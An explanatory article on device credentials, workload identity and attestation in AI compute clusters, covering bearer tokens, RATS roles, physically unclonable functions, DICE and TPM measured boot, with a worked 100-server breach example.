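# Device credentials and workload identity: what attesting a compute node does for the security of AI clusters

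## Device credentials, workload identity and attestation: the terms

An AI cluster is a group of servers that train machine-learning models or run finished ones for users. A training job fetches data from a storage service and saves its partly trained model there. An inference service, which answers users with a finished model, loads that model's weights when it starts. Other programs share the same network, so the storage service needs proof of where each request comes from. Servers prove this with two kinds of credential. A device credential is a secret or key that identifies a piece of hardware, such as a key inside a security chip on the server's main board. A workload identity is a short-lived credential that a platform issues to identify a program it runs.

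Differences between credentials matter most after a break-in. An intruder who controls a server finds the credentials of everything that runs there, and the damage depends on what those credentials give access to, where they work and how long they last. "Weak" and "strong" each cover several properties of a credential that vary independently. For example, a key that is nearly impossible to copy may carry no information about the software that uses it, and an intruder can copy some tokens in a second even though they identify the software exactly.

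### Nodes, workloads and credentials

A node is one server in the cluster together with its operating system. A workload is a program or service, such as a training job or an inference service, and one node usually runs several. Kubernetes is an open-source system that places programs on servers, in units called pods, and restarts them when they fail.

One workload can also have copies on many nodes. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, treats the workload as a logical entity and calls each running copy a workload instance. It lets each operator choose whether an identifier denotes the whole service or a single instance. If twenty copies of a service share one identifier, a credential stolen from any of them lets the thief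 pose as the whole service.

A credential ties such an identifier to something its owner can show. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written for human users, describes a credential as a record that binds an identity to an authenticator, something the user possesses and controls. For a program, the authenticator is a secret string or a private key.

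Authentication checks that proof. Authorisation separately decides whether the identity may do what it requests. Salowey and colleagues warn operators against treating authentication as authorisation, because a valid credential shows only that a trusted issuer issued it and that the presenter controls the matching key. An inference service for one model can authenticate to the storage service without being allowed to read another model's weights. An intruder with a stolen identity therefore gets whatever access the operator's rules give that identity, which may be to one file or the whole store.

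### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

Many workload credentials are tokens, short pieces of signed text that typically contain a name and an expiry time. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. Operators must therefore keep the token secret in storage and on the network, which is hard to do consistently. Salowey and colleagues describe how a workload may receive its credential through a file, an environment variable or a local network service. The workload then sends a bearer token to the services it calls. An application that logs the headers of incoming requests also logs those tokens, and other systems with looser access controls may hold copies of the log.

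In proof of possession, the credential contains a public key, and the sender must show that it holds the matching private key. In a challenge-response exchange, the receiver sends a random value, called a nonce. The sender signs it with the private key, and the receiver checks the signature against the public key. The sender never transmits the private key, so a token copied from a log file is useless on its own. Jones, Bradley and Tschofenig specified how a JSON Web Token, a widely used token format, can declare which key its presenter must hold. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026), a current IETF draft, defines such a proof for workloads.

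This helps less on a compromised server. If the private key is in a file or ordinary memory, an intruder who controls the operating system can copy it along with the token.

Attackers can forge credentials as well as steal them. An identity system signs its tokens or certificates with an issuer key, and anyone who obtains that key can make valid credentials for any name without breaking into the node where the real workload runs. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US federal agencies and cloud providers, covers both forgery and theft, but they need different defences because protecting tokens from theft does not protect the issuer key.

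### Attestation

Attestation is signed evidence about a machine or program, which a verifier checks before anyone grants access. Unlike a name and a key, it provides information about the software on the other end. The evidence usually contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of pieces of software. A hash changes if even one byte of the software changes, and another component records it before the software runs.

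*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334) provides the standard vocabulary. It defines roles and the messages between them, but does not prescribe a protocol or hardware. The table below applies the main roles to an inference server that needs a key to decrypt a model's weights.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Collects claims about itself and sends them as evidence | The inference server |
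| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Uses the attestation result to decide on access | The service that holds the decryption key |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that acceptable software produces | The team that builds the server's software |

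The exchange begins when the verifier sends a nonce. A protected part of the server, the attesting environment, has already collected hashes of the bootloader and the operating-system kernel. It signs them together with the nonce to produce the evidence. The verifier checks the signature using the manufacturer's endorsement, typically a certificate for the signing key, and compares the hashes with the reference values. It then signs an attestation result. The key service applies its own policy to this result and either releases the key or refuses. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attacker who can alter the policies, the endorsements or the reference values can defeat the procedure without touching the server.

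The result can reach the key service by two routes. In RFC 9334's passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, stores the signed result and presents it to one service after another. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the service, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result directly. The passport model avoids repeated checks, but an intruder can copy the stored result and use it like any bearer token unless the result refers to a key that the server must prove it holds.

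Measurement proceeds in layers. Boot code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the kernel, and the kernel can go on to hash an application. Nothing measures the lowest layer, so the verifier has to accept it on the manufacturer's word. This layer is a root of trust, a component whose correct behavior the rest of the attestation assumes. The signing key also needs protection, since anyone who extracts it can sign false evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe protections ranging from ordinary process isolation by the operating system to special hardware that resists attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or measure its power consumption. A server that "supports attestation" could fall anywhere in that range.

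Time is a further weak point. A nonce shows that the server signed its evidence after the verifier's request, but it does not date the measurements inside. A server that booted thirty days ago can put a signature one second old on hashes thirty days old. For nonce-based exchanges RFC 9334 bounds the age of a claim with a sum:

(time of appraisal − time of sending the nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

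The server in this example fails a one-day threshold. The verifier reads the interval since the nonce from its own clock, but it has to trust the server's attesting environment to report the interval between measurement and signing correctly.

Even a fresh measurement may not reveal a break-in, because a boot-time hash identifies the software that started. If an intruder exploits a flaw in that software while it runs, the hashes don't change and still match the reference values.

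The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) adds two practical conditions. A verifier must control privileges that it grants or withholds, because merely logging results that nobody reads has no effect on security. And a software hash means little to a customer until something connects it to an audit or to published code. The group is an industry consortium that publishes attestation standards and has an interest in their use, but both conditions limit what can be claimed for the technology. The group also explains that operators may hesitate to enforce attestation because a false failure can lead them to reject hardware worth millions, and a large machine with almost no spare parts may sit idle.

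"Attestation" is also used more loosely. Salowey and colleagues deliberately define it broadly, and *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) describes one case that the broad sense covers. In SPIRE, an open-source system that issues workload identities, an agent "attests" a program by querying the operating system or Kubernetes on the same node about it. This is a local lookup that sends no signed evidence to a remote verifier.

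### Three questions behind "weak" and "strong"

If a credential is a string in a file, an intruder can copy it off the machine with one command. A private key created inside a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps keys and signs with them internally, is designed never to leave the chip. The intruder can still send requests to the chip for as long as the break-in lasts. Protection against copying therefore restricts where and when a stolen identity works, but doesn't stop an intruder from using it on the compromised server.

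It also matters whether a credential names a chip, a node or a program. A manufacturer's certificate may establish only that a chip is genuine, and Birkholz and colleagues caution against granting access on that basis. Their example is a company that wants to admit its own laptops to its network, but not every healthy laptop from the same maker. A credential for a node is narrower but covers every program on that node. A credential for a program is narrower still, though the system may not isolate programs from one another as strongly as their separate credentials suggest. *C8s* (2026) describes one such design, which runs each Kubernetes node as a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts against the host and whose software it can attest. The system issues a credential for the node and a separate certificate for each pod. Inside the node, however, only the Linux kernel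 separates the containers, so an intruder who defeats the kernel also defeats the separation between the pods' certificates.

A device key can sign for an operating system under an intruder's control as well as for a clean one, unless its use depends on a measurement of the software. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy for governing the identities of AI systems, likewise distinguishes the credential, which proves the identity, from attestation, which proves the integrity of what lies beneath that identity.

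A credential's binding is its tie to a chip, a node, a program or a measured software state, together with how hard that tie is to break. Ranking bindings on a single scale can hide whether the credential is tied to something different or the tie is harder to break. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for authenticating AI agents, uses such a scale. Tokens obtained through a broker for older services rank no higher than AL1. Keys in a TPM, or in the Secure Enclave of an Apple device, typically reach AL2, and keys that a service releases only to an environment with the expected measurement reach AL3. The step from AL1 to AL2 mostly makes credentials harder to copy, while the step to AL3 ties them to software state. AL3 doesn't necessarily resist theft better than AL2, because a flaw in a program can leak a key released into its memory, but the program can't read a key that stays in a TPM.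 *Agent Authenticator* limits the damage by making cloud credentials last for only one task, but the level doesn't show a credential's lifetime either.

Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) are circuits that exploit tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Engineers call a PUF weak or strong according to how many challenge-response pairs it offers, so the labels do not rank its security.

### Reach, and a cluster of 100 servers

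In lateral movement, an intruder moves from the first compromised system to others. Salowey and colleagues list it among the uses of a stolen credential. An intruder's reach from one node consists of the identities the intruder can use, where those identities work, and for how long. Reach does not include what each identity is authorised to do, so an operator can make a wide reach less harmful by giving every identity few rights.

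An example cluster has 100 servers. One training job occupies 60 of them, and six inference services share the other 40. Each of those 40 servers runs one copy of each of three services, which makes 120 running copies, with each service on 20 servers. The cluster has seven workloads, each with its own identity. An intruder gains administrator rights on one inference server and can read its files and the ordinary memory of its programs. Very different credentials can be compared by what this intruder could do with each.

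In the crudest arrangement, all seven workloads share one static key. Each of the 100 servers stores a copy, and the cluster's services accept it as proof of any of the seven names. The key is not tied to a chip or a node, does not distinguish one program from another, and contains no information about software.

The intruder finds the key in a file and gains all seven identities. The captured server needs only three of them. The other four belong to three inference services that run elsewhere and to the training job, which does not run on any of the 40 inference servers. The key works from anywhere, including a machine outside the cluster unknown to the operator. Breaking into any of the other 99 servers would have given the intruder the same key, so the whole cluster is only as secure as its least secure server.

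The key also works until someone replaces it. NIST calls such a value a long-term authentication secret, which allows impersonation until a manual reset. Replacing the key, called rotation, is awkward here because all 100 servers must receive the new one at about the same time or some of them lose access. The operator may also be slow to notice that rotation is needed. Logs record the name that a sender claimed, and the same key works for all seven names, so a forged request from the "training job" looks like a real one. Rotation also doesn't help while the intruder keeps administrator rights on the captured server, because that server receives the new key too.

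## Physically unclonable functions: a key derived from the chip

The shared key in the example cluster is easy to steal because every server keeps it in a file. A physically unclonable function (PUF) gives a chip a secret that it does not have to store. When the chip starts, it measures small manufacturing differences in its silicon and computes the secret from them. Two chips of the same design, even from the same wafer, produce different secrets, and the manufacturer can neither choose nor predict them.

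### Start-up bits in memory

Most processors contain static random-access memory (SRAM), a fast memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Each cell stores one bit in six transistors, four of which form two inverters that hold each other in one of two states, 0 or 1. *Public-Key Based Authentication Architecture for IoT Devices Using PUF* (2020) traces the secret to random variation in the transistors, which leaves one inverter slightly stronger than the other even though designers make them symmetrical. When the power comes on, the cell has no stored value, and the imbalance usually tips it into the same state each time. The imbalance does not appear in the layout files, so someone who steals the design learns nothing about a particular chip's start-up bits.

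Engineers call the input to a PUF a challenge and the output a response. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026), a survey of hardware security for small connected devices, describes SRAM PUFs, in which the challenge is a memory address and the response is the start-up value at that address. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) describes PUFs in ordinary main memory, where some cells lose their charge sooner than others if the chip stops refreshing them. A ring-oscillator PUF compares the speeds of loops of inverters that are designed to be identical.

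Responses are noisy. A cell whose inverters match almost exactly can start as either 0 or 1, and temperature, supply voltage and ageing can change the start-up value of other cells.

### Weak and strong PUFs

A weak PUF accepts few challenges, often only one. The SRAM PUF is weak in this sense, because an attacker who can read its responses needs very little storage to keep them all. The chip therefore has to keep the responses secret and derive a key from them, which it then uses like any other key. Hashing the responses before they leave the chip may not be enough to protect them. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) warns that if the chip adds no nonce, an attacker who controls the challenges can reconstruct an SRAM PUF's whole response by comparing hashes.

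A strong PUF accepts so many challenges that nobody can record all the responses, which allows authentication without a key. At the factory, a server sends the chip several thousand random challenges and records the responses. To authenticate the chip later, the server repeats one of those challenges and checks that the new response matches the recorded one, allowing for a few wrong bits. It then discards the pair, because an eavesdropper could replay the response. The chip needs almost no cryptography, which suits a cheap sensor, but the server has to hold a table of secrets for every device. Some attestation schemes replace the table with a software model of each device's PUF, and Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Teamwork Makes TEE Work*, point out that a leak of the model breaks such a scheme.

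### From a noisy response to an exact key

A cryptographic key must be exactly the same every time the chip derives it. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) notes that when a hash function computes the key from the response, one flipped bit in the response changes many bits of the key. A fuzzy extractor is a pair of procedures that together produce the same key even when a few bits of the response flip.

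The first procedure, enrolment, runs once. The chip reads its response Y and picks a random codeword C, a bit string with enough built-in redundancy to survive some errors. It stores only the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two, which engineers call helper data:

W = C ⊕ Y

The second procedure runs whenever the chip needs its key. The chip reads a new, slightly different response Y′ and computes

W ⊕ Y′ = C ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y′)

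The result is the old codeword C with an error wherever the two readings differ. The chip corrects the errors to recover C and derives the key from it. A different chip's response is unrelated to Y, so it gets only noise from the same helper data.

Suppose that each cell differs from its enrolled value one time in ten, independently of the others. Without correction, a 128-bit key would come out right about once in 720,000 attempts. The simplest remedy is a repetition code, which spreads each key bit over several cells and takes a majority vote. With five cells per bit, the vote fails when at least three cells are wrong:

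10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The key is correct only if all 128 votes are, so an error rate of 0.86% per bit produces a wrong key with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0086)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.67. Using fifteen cells per bit lowers the failure rate to about 0.0034% per bit and 0.4% per key, but requires 1,920 cells instead of 640.

Avoiding unstable cells often takes fewer resources than correcting their errors. In *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026) tested a ring-oscillator PUF on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers configure after manufacture. Repeated readings of the same PUF differed in 0–2% of bits. After the team discarded the least reliable tenth of the comparisons, they differed in only 0–0.2%, while different PUFs still differed in 49.2–49.5% of bits, close to the ideal of half. With a five-fold repetition code, recovery of a 512-bit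 secret fails about 4% of the time at a 2% error rate, but only about once in 25,000 attempts at 0.2%. Sisinni and colleagues report a million successful recoveries of a 512-bit key.

Those statistics come from ten copies of the PUF on one board. The tests under varying conditions used three boards at 10–50 °C. A server chip that restarts after heavy work can be hotter than that, so these results are not enough to determine how often a real server would fail to recover its key.

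### What the helper data reveals

Helper data usually sits in ordinary storage, so a careful designer assumes the attacker has it. For a key bit k spread over five cells y₁ to y₅, the helper data contains k ⊕ y₁, k ⊕ y₂ and so on. XORing two entries cancels k and shows whether the two cells agree. This doesn't reveal k if cells start as 0 and 1 equally often, because the same helper data fits k = 0 with one pattern of cells and k = 1 with the opposite pattern, and both are equally likely.

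*PUF for the Commons* (2023), a study of PUFs in embedded operating systems, reports a measured bias of 0.596 in its SRAM, meaning that about 60% of cells start as 1, and explains that this bias makes the public helper data leak information about the key. If cells are mostly 1, a group of helper bits that are mostly 0 suggests that the key bit k is 1. At a bias of 0.596, a simple calculation shows that this guess is right 68% of the time for groups of five cells and 78% for groups of fifteen. Longer groups therefore make the key easier to guess, though they also make it more reliable. An attacker's best first guess at a whole 128-bit key succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻⁷² for groups of five and 2⁻⁴⁷ for groups of fifteen, against the intended 2⁻¹²⁸.

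The remedy is to collect more secret bits than the key needs and hash them down. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) treats this entropy extraction as a standard part of a fuzzy extractor. With fifteen cells per bit and the bias above, a full-strength 128-bit key would need at least 350 secret bits, or more than 5,000 cells. The chip can also leak information while it corrects errors. Sisinni and colleagues state that they do not claim their helper-data scheme resists an attacker who observes intermediate values during recovery.

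### Modelling and cloning attacks

"Unclonable" describes how hard it is to build a second chip with the same variations. An attacker can instead imitate the first chip's behaviour. *New Family of Stream Ciphers as Physically Clone-Resistant VLSI-Structures* (2019) defines this attack as successful if it produces an algorithm that nobody can distinguish from the original PUF on almost all challenges.

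Strong PUFs are exposed to this because anyone can send them challenges and read the responses. The best-known type, the arbiter PUF, sends two signals through a chain of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight on or swap paths. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs a response that records which signal arrived first. A chain of 64 stages accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. But the difference in arrival time is a sum of one contribution per stage, with signs set by the challenge, plus a constant, so there are only 65 unknown numbers. A standard classifier can fit them to the challenge-response pairs an attacker collects and predict the responses to new challenges.

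*Digitally Mutating NV-FPGAs into Physically Clone-Resistant Units* (2019) traces modelling attacks to Lim's first model of an arbiter PUF, and describes later work that modelled more complicated designs and then many kinds of PUF with machine learning. Designers responded by combining the outputs of several chains with XOR, so that a simple sum no longer describes the result. However, *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) cites a 2025 attack on XOR arbiter PUFs in which the attacker chooses the challenges. A finished model is software, so an attacker can use it to impersonate the chip from any computer, and can copy it as easily as the static key in the example cluster.

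Designers now report how well their circuits resist models trained to predict their responses. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 design by Xu and others that reportedly withstands models trained on 200 million challenge-response pairs. The survey by Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi lists a 2025 design by Cao and others, made of randomly arranged tiny wires, whose responses AI attacks predicted with less than 62% accuracy. If each response is a single bit, blind guessing gets 50%. Both results cover only the attacks the designers tried, and given the history of arbiter PUFs, new methods may do better.

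The other defence is to hide the responses from outsiders. Some protocols disguise them or split them into shares. Sisinni and colleagues instead use a weak PUF that the chip reads only while it boots and never exposes. An attacker then has no data to train a model on and has to get at the hardware.

*Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) describes an attack that physically cloned an SRAM PUF. The attackers learned the start-up values of the target and then reproduced them in a second chip of the same type. They worked through the back of the chip because the usual countermeasures look for tampering at the front. The first clone took about twenty hours of laboratory time, and later ones took less than three. SRAM PUFs are therefore not literally unclonable, but the attack requires the chip, a laboratory and trained staff. It matters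 much more for a sensor on a lamp post than for a server in a guarded building.

An easier attack uses the memory interface. SRAM PUFs often share ordinary on-chip buses, and *Physical and Mechatronic Security* notes that an attacker who controls such an interface can read the memory and clone the PUF. So a server would need to block access to its PUF memory before it starts any software that an intruder might control.

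### DICE: adding software to the identity

A key from a PUF identifies only the chip. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, makes the identity depend on the software as well. It starts from a unique device secret (UDS), which may come from a PUF or from protected storage. Code in read-only memory hashes the first piece of changeable software and combines the hash with the secret. Sisinni and colleagues give the calculation as

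CDI₀ = HMAC(UDS, Hash(layer 0))

where HMAC is a keyed hash and CDI stands for compound device identifier. Nobody can work back from the result to the UDS. Each layer of software then does the same for the next one:

CDIₙ₊₁ = HMAC(CDIₙ, Hash(layer n+1))

If an attacker alters the bootloader, every later value in the chain changes too. The altered machine therefore cannot compute the approved machine's keys or decrypt data that the approved software encrypted under its own key.

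A remote service receives only public keys, so it needs certificates to link them to software. Each layer derives a key pair from its CDI, and the layer below it signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the measurement of the software. The chain ends in a certificate that the manufacturer signed for the device's root key. A verifier can follow the chain to identify the chip and the software that booted. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes replacing the manufacturer at the top of the chain with independent inspectors. They would examine each chip after fabrication and publish its PUF public key in a blockchain record, and verifiers would have to trust the inspection.

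Sisinni and colleagues built a complete version on an FPGA with a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. At its first start, the chip generates a random seed, which serves as the UDS, and masks it with the PUF response as in the helper-data scheme above. The chip derives its root key pair from the seed and sends the manufacturer only a certificate request, the helper data and the list of unreliable comparisons to skip. The manufacturer signs a certificate without seeing the private key. The process takes about 30 minutes, about 29 of which are spent enrolling the PUF, but each device goes through it only once and many devices can do it in parallel.

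On every later start, the boot code recovers the seed, derives the root key and checks it against the certificate. It then verifies the signature on the Security Monitor of Keystone, the next software to run, and measures the monitor. Keystone is an open-source system for enclaves, which are programs that the processor isolates from the operating system. The boot code signs a certificate for the monitor, passes CDI₀ to it, erases the seed and the root key, and locks access to the PUF, even for the monitor, until the next reset. These steps add less than 1% to the boot time.

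If ageing or heat changes the response more than the error correction can repair, the recovered key no longer matches the certificate and the machine does not boot. Sisinni and colleagues present this as a safety property, since the machine can never continue under a wrong identity. But a cluster operator also loses a healthy server until someone enrols it again.

The team tried to boot firmware with altered, invalid and missing signatures, to replay enrolment requests and to read keys from untrusted software, and the design blocked each attempt. They did not measure power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, and excluded attackers who open the chip.

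The protection is strongest for the root key. The monitor needs CDI₀ in its memory to derive the identities of enclaves, so an intruder who breaks into the monitor can copy that value. The intruder can then use the formula to compute the identity of any enclave on that machine, including ones that never ran, because the hashes of approved programs are not secret. The copied value still works after a restart, until the firmware changes. A firmware update gives the machine a new CDI₀, which the intruder cannot compute without the UDS. The repair is complete only when verifiers also stop accepting certificates for the old version.

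### JANUS: a PUF inside the attestation itself

Zhang and colleagues argue that a key derived from a PUF is no stronger than an ordinary one once the chip has computed it, because an attacker who extracts the key can sign false evidence. Their system, JANUS, queries the PUF during attestation. It is meant for trusted execution environments (isolated areas such as enclaves).

At registration, a device hashes its approved application to get the measurement M and feeds M to the PUF as a challenge. The response, PUF(M), depends on both the program and the chip. A manager publishes a hash of this response on a shared blockchain. When a verifier later sends a fresh challenge, the device computes PUF(M) again, signs it with the processor's normal attestation key and returns it encrypted. The verifier checks the signature, hashes the response and compares it with the published value. An attacker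 who has stolen the attestation key can produce the signature but not the response. Raw responses never cross the network unencrypted, so an eavesdropper cannot collect them to train a model of the PUF.

The prototype ran on a Dell server with an attached PUF and on a small NXP microcontroller board with a built-in SRAM PUF. Attestation took about 5 milliseconds on the server and 510 on the board, so speed would not be an obstacle in a data centre. The security argument is harder to transfer to that setting because Zhang and colleagues assume processors that already contain a suitable PUF, leave its integration out of scope, and treat the attested application as honest. On a compromised machine, security would depend largely on which programs may query the PUF, since a malicious program that could submit the approved M itself would receive the approved response.

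### Using a key without copying it

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can authenticate to a storage service as that server without extracting its key. The intruder passes each nonce from the service to whatever software or hardware on the server does the signing, and returns a valid signature. This also works from another computer, if the intruder relays each nonce to the captured server and each signature back.

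An intruder cannot make new signatures once the operator removes the intruder or switches off the machine, but sessions and tokens already obtained with the key may remain valid for a while. Where a protocol accepts a timestamp in place of a nonce, the intruder can also prepare signatures with future dates before losing access. The operator should therefore revoke the server's certificate after a break-in, even if the key never left the chip.

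DICE narrows the problem but does not remove it. In the RISC-V design, enclaves do not hold their own keys and must request signatures from the monitor. An intruder in the ordinary operating system cannot make that request for an enclave, and an enclave with different code gets a different identity. But an intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved enclave while it runs can request signatures in its name, because the enclave was measured before the break-in. TPMs and confidential virtual machines have the same weakness.

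Without DICE or something like it, a PUF key identifies the node but not the workload running on it. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi make the related point that a device with authentic chips can still be compromised if someone has altered or replaced another part.

The survey nonetheless prefers PUFs and hybrid designs to software-only protection, which is reasonable for the cheap, exposed devices it covers. Thieves can take these devices apart, and a separate security chip costs too much to include. An AI server is expensive, can easily accommodate such a chip and usually stands behind locked doors. Its most likely intruder comes in over the network, and a PUF-derived key protects against that intruder about as well as a well-guarded stored key does.

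This may partly explain why public examples from AI data centres are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues list commercial PUFs in microcontrollers, FPGAs, medical wearables and SIM cards. They also name Intel SGX, the enclave technology in some of Intel's processors, but the Intel document they appear to cite is about the company's programmable chips. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre processors, including graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). According to Sisinni and colleagues, it supports DICE-style identities but relies on stored secrets. Manufacturers do not publish every detail of their chips, so it is unclear whether any widely used AI accelerator derives its identity from a PUF.

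In the example cluster, a PUF key in each of the 100 servers would reduce the number of identities the intruder could use from seven to the three that the captured server needs, provided that the cluster's services accept each server's key only for the workloads assigned to that server. The intruder could use those three identities only through the captured server and could not take the key away. However, the key would not help anyone distinguish a request made by a real inference service from one made by the intruder.

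## Trusted Platform Modules: a server key with a record of what booted

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) holds a server's keys and records the software that the server loaded when it started. A verifier can ask for a signed copy of that record. When the software changes, a TPM's keys stay the same and the change appears in the record, whereas in DICE the key changes.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) distinguishes three ways to build a TPM. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the main board. Its maker can harden it against being opened and probed, but someone with access to the board can listen on the wires between the chip and the processor. An integrated TPM runs in an isolated part of the processor, which removes those wires but makes the security of its keys depend on that isolation. A virtual TPM is software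 that a host provides to its virtual machines, so its secrets are only as safe as the host.

### Three kinds of key

Each TPM comes with an endorsement key, which it derives from a secret seed. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half. The same seed yields the same key even after someone wipes the server's disk and clears the TPM. Exceptions are rare, but William Roberts notes in the mailing-list thread *Device Identity Attestation with tpm2-tools* (Struk, 2020) that the specification allows a command that replaces the seed. Parno points out in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* that the certificate guarantees only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, and does not identify the computer that contains it.

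The TPM signs reports about the server's state with an attestation key. It creates this key on request and marks it as restricted, meaning it will sign a report with the key only if it produced that report itself. Malware on the server can therefore request a report but cannot choose its contents.

The device identity (DevID) key lets the server authenticate to other machines. Its certificate follows IEEE standard 802.1AR, and the Trusted Computing Group compares it to a cryptographic serial-number plate. The manufacturer can install an initial DevID at the factory. The owner can add a local DevID, with a certificate from the owner's authority and a name from the owner's naming scheme, like an asset tag.

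A DevID key has to sign whatever nonce a challenger sends. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) warn in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* that malware could therefore use it to sign a fabricated report, so they require a separate attestation key for reports.

### Credential activation

An owner who recognises a server's endorsement key still has to find out whether a new attestation key is in the same chip. The endorsement key can't simply sign a statement to that effect, because by default it can only decrypt. Credential activation uses decryption as the proof instead:

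1. The server's software asks the TPM to create an attestation key. It sends the public halves of both keys to an enrolment service, along with the endorsement certificate.
2. The service checks the certificate or looks up the endorsement key in a list. It picks a random secret and encrypts it to the endorsement key. The encryption also depends on the attestation key's name, which is a hash of its public half and its properties.
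3. The server passes the package to its TPM. The TPM decrypts it with the endorsement key and releases the secret only if the attestation key with that name is loaded in the same chip.
4. The server returns the secret, and the service signs a certificate for the attestation key.

A thief who copies the endorsement certificate to another machine fails at the third step. In the vendor blog post *Anchoring trust in silicon*, Costello writes that the TPM needs both private keys to decrypt the package. This is slightly inaccurate, because the endorsement key does the decrypting and the attestation key only has to be present.

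The procedure does not reveal which firmware the TPM itself runs, although a flaw in that firmware could expose every key in the chip. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes a variant that reveals the firmware version without adding network messages. The service encrypts a temporary key to the endorsement key, and the TPM uses the temporary key to authenticate a statement about the attestation key. Every such statement includes the firmware version.

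Neither variant establishes which server contains the TPM. The group refers to Platform Certificates for that, in which a manufacturer describes a computer's components and identifies the endorsement key of its TPM.

### Measured boot and the quote

A TPM has between 8 and 24 platform configuration registers, each large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register during boot. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of that value joined to a new measurement:

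new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Suppose a register starts at zero, the firmware records the hash b of the bootloader, and the bootloader records the hash k of the kernel. The register ends at H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ k), where H is the hash function. If an intruder has altered the bootloader, the firmware records a different hash, b′, before the altered code runs. That code can add measurements but cannot remove b′. To reach the approved value, the intruder would need a measurement m that makes H(H(0 ‖ b′) ‖ m) equal to H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ k), and finding one amounts to breaking the hash function. A restart clears the register, but the firmware then measures the bootloader again.

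The whole record depends on the first code to run, its root of trust. Fedorkow and colleagues stress that the TPM cannot provide evidence that this code is trustworthy, so the server's manufacturer has to protect it by other means, such as storing it in firmware that nobody can change.

To check a server, a verifier sends a nonce and names the registers it wants. The TPM packages their values with the nonce and signs the package with the attestation key, producing a quote. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, explains that without the nonce, an attacker could collect a clean answer before infecting a device and present it afterwards.

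A register holds only the combined result of many measurements, so the server also sends an event log listing each one. The log is unsigned and an intruder can edit it, but the verifier recomputes the register values from the log and compares them with the quote. If the intruder has deleted the entry for a malicious driver, the values will not match. The verifier can therefore detect altered boot software without trusting the operating system to report it.

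### Judging a quote across a fleet

A correct signature, the right nonce and a consistent log show that a particular TPM recorded particular hashes. To decide whether those hashes are acceptable, the verifier needs reference values, signed by someone it trusts, for every approved release of the firmware, bootloader and kernel. It also needs a policy for hashes that don't match. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of a server that booted from a removable drive, which some administrators would treat as a security violation and others as an authorised recovery.

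Each software update changes the hashes, which gives the verifier more values to keep track of. Suppose a fleet partway through several updates has three firmware versions, two bootloaders and four kernels in use. If all the measurements went into one register, it could have 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 acceptable final values. With separate registers or a log, the verifier needs only 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 hashes. Manufacturers conventionally use register 0 for firmware code, register 4 for the bootloader and register 10 for measurements by the operating system, so a new kernel does not change the firmware's register.

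The number of hashes rises steeply once the operating system is running. Linux can extend a register each time it launches a program, but programs start in an unpredictable order, and a different order produces a different final value. The verifier therefore can't compare the register with a single expected value and has to check the log entry by entry. Fedorkow and colleagues note that reconstructing one register may involve thousands of files and other objects.

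During an update, an operator has to give the verifier the new reference values before the first updated server restarts, or healthy servers will fail the check. The old values have to remain valid until the last server has restarted. The operator should then withdraw them, because otherwise an intruder could boot an old kernel with a known flaw and still pass.

Fedorkow and colleagues' procedure is for routers, switches and firewalls, whose manufacturers usually ship the software as one package and can sign its reference values. It excludes devices that a customer assembles from several vendors' parts, as well as virtual machines and containers. An AI server is harder to cover because its operator typically combines firmware, drivers and an operating system from several suppliers, and has to collect or calculate many of the reference values. The Trusted Computing Group adds that graphics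 accelerators, disk controllers and management controllers are separate computers with their own roots of trust. A quote from the server's TPM may therefore show little about the firmware on its GPUs.

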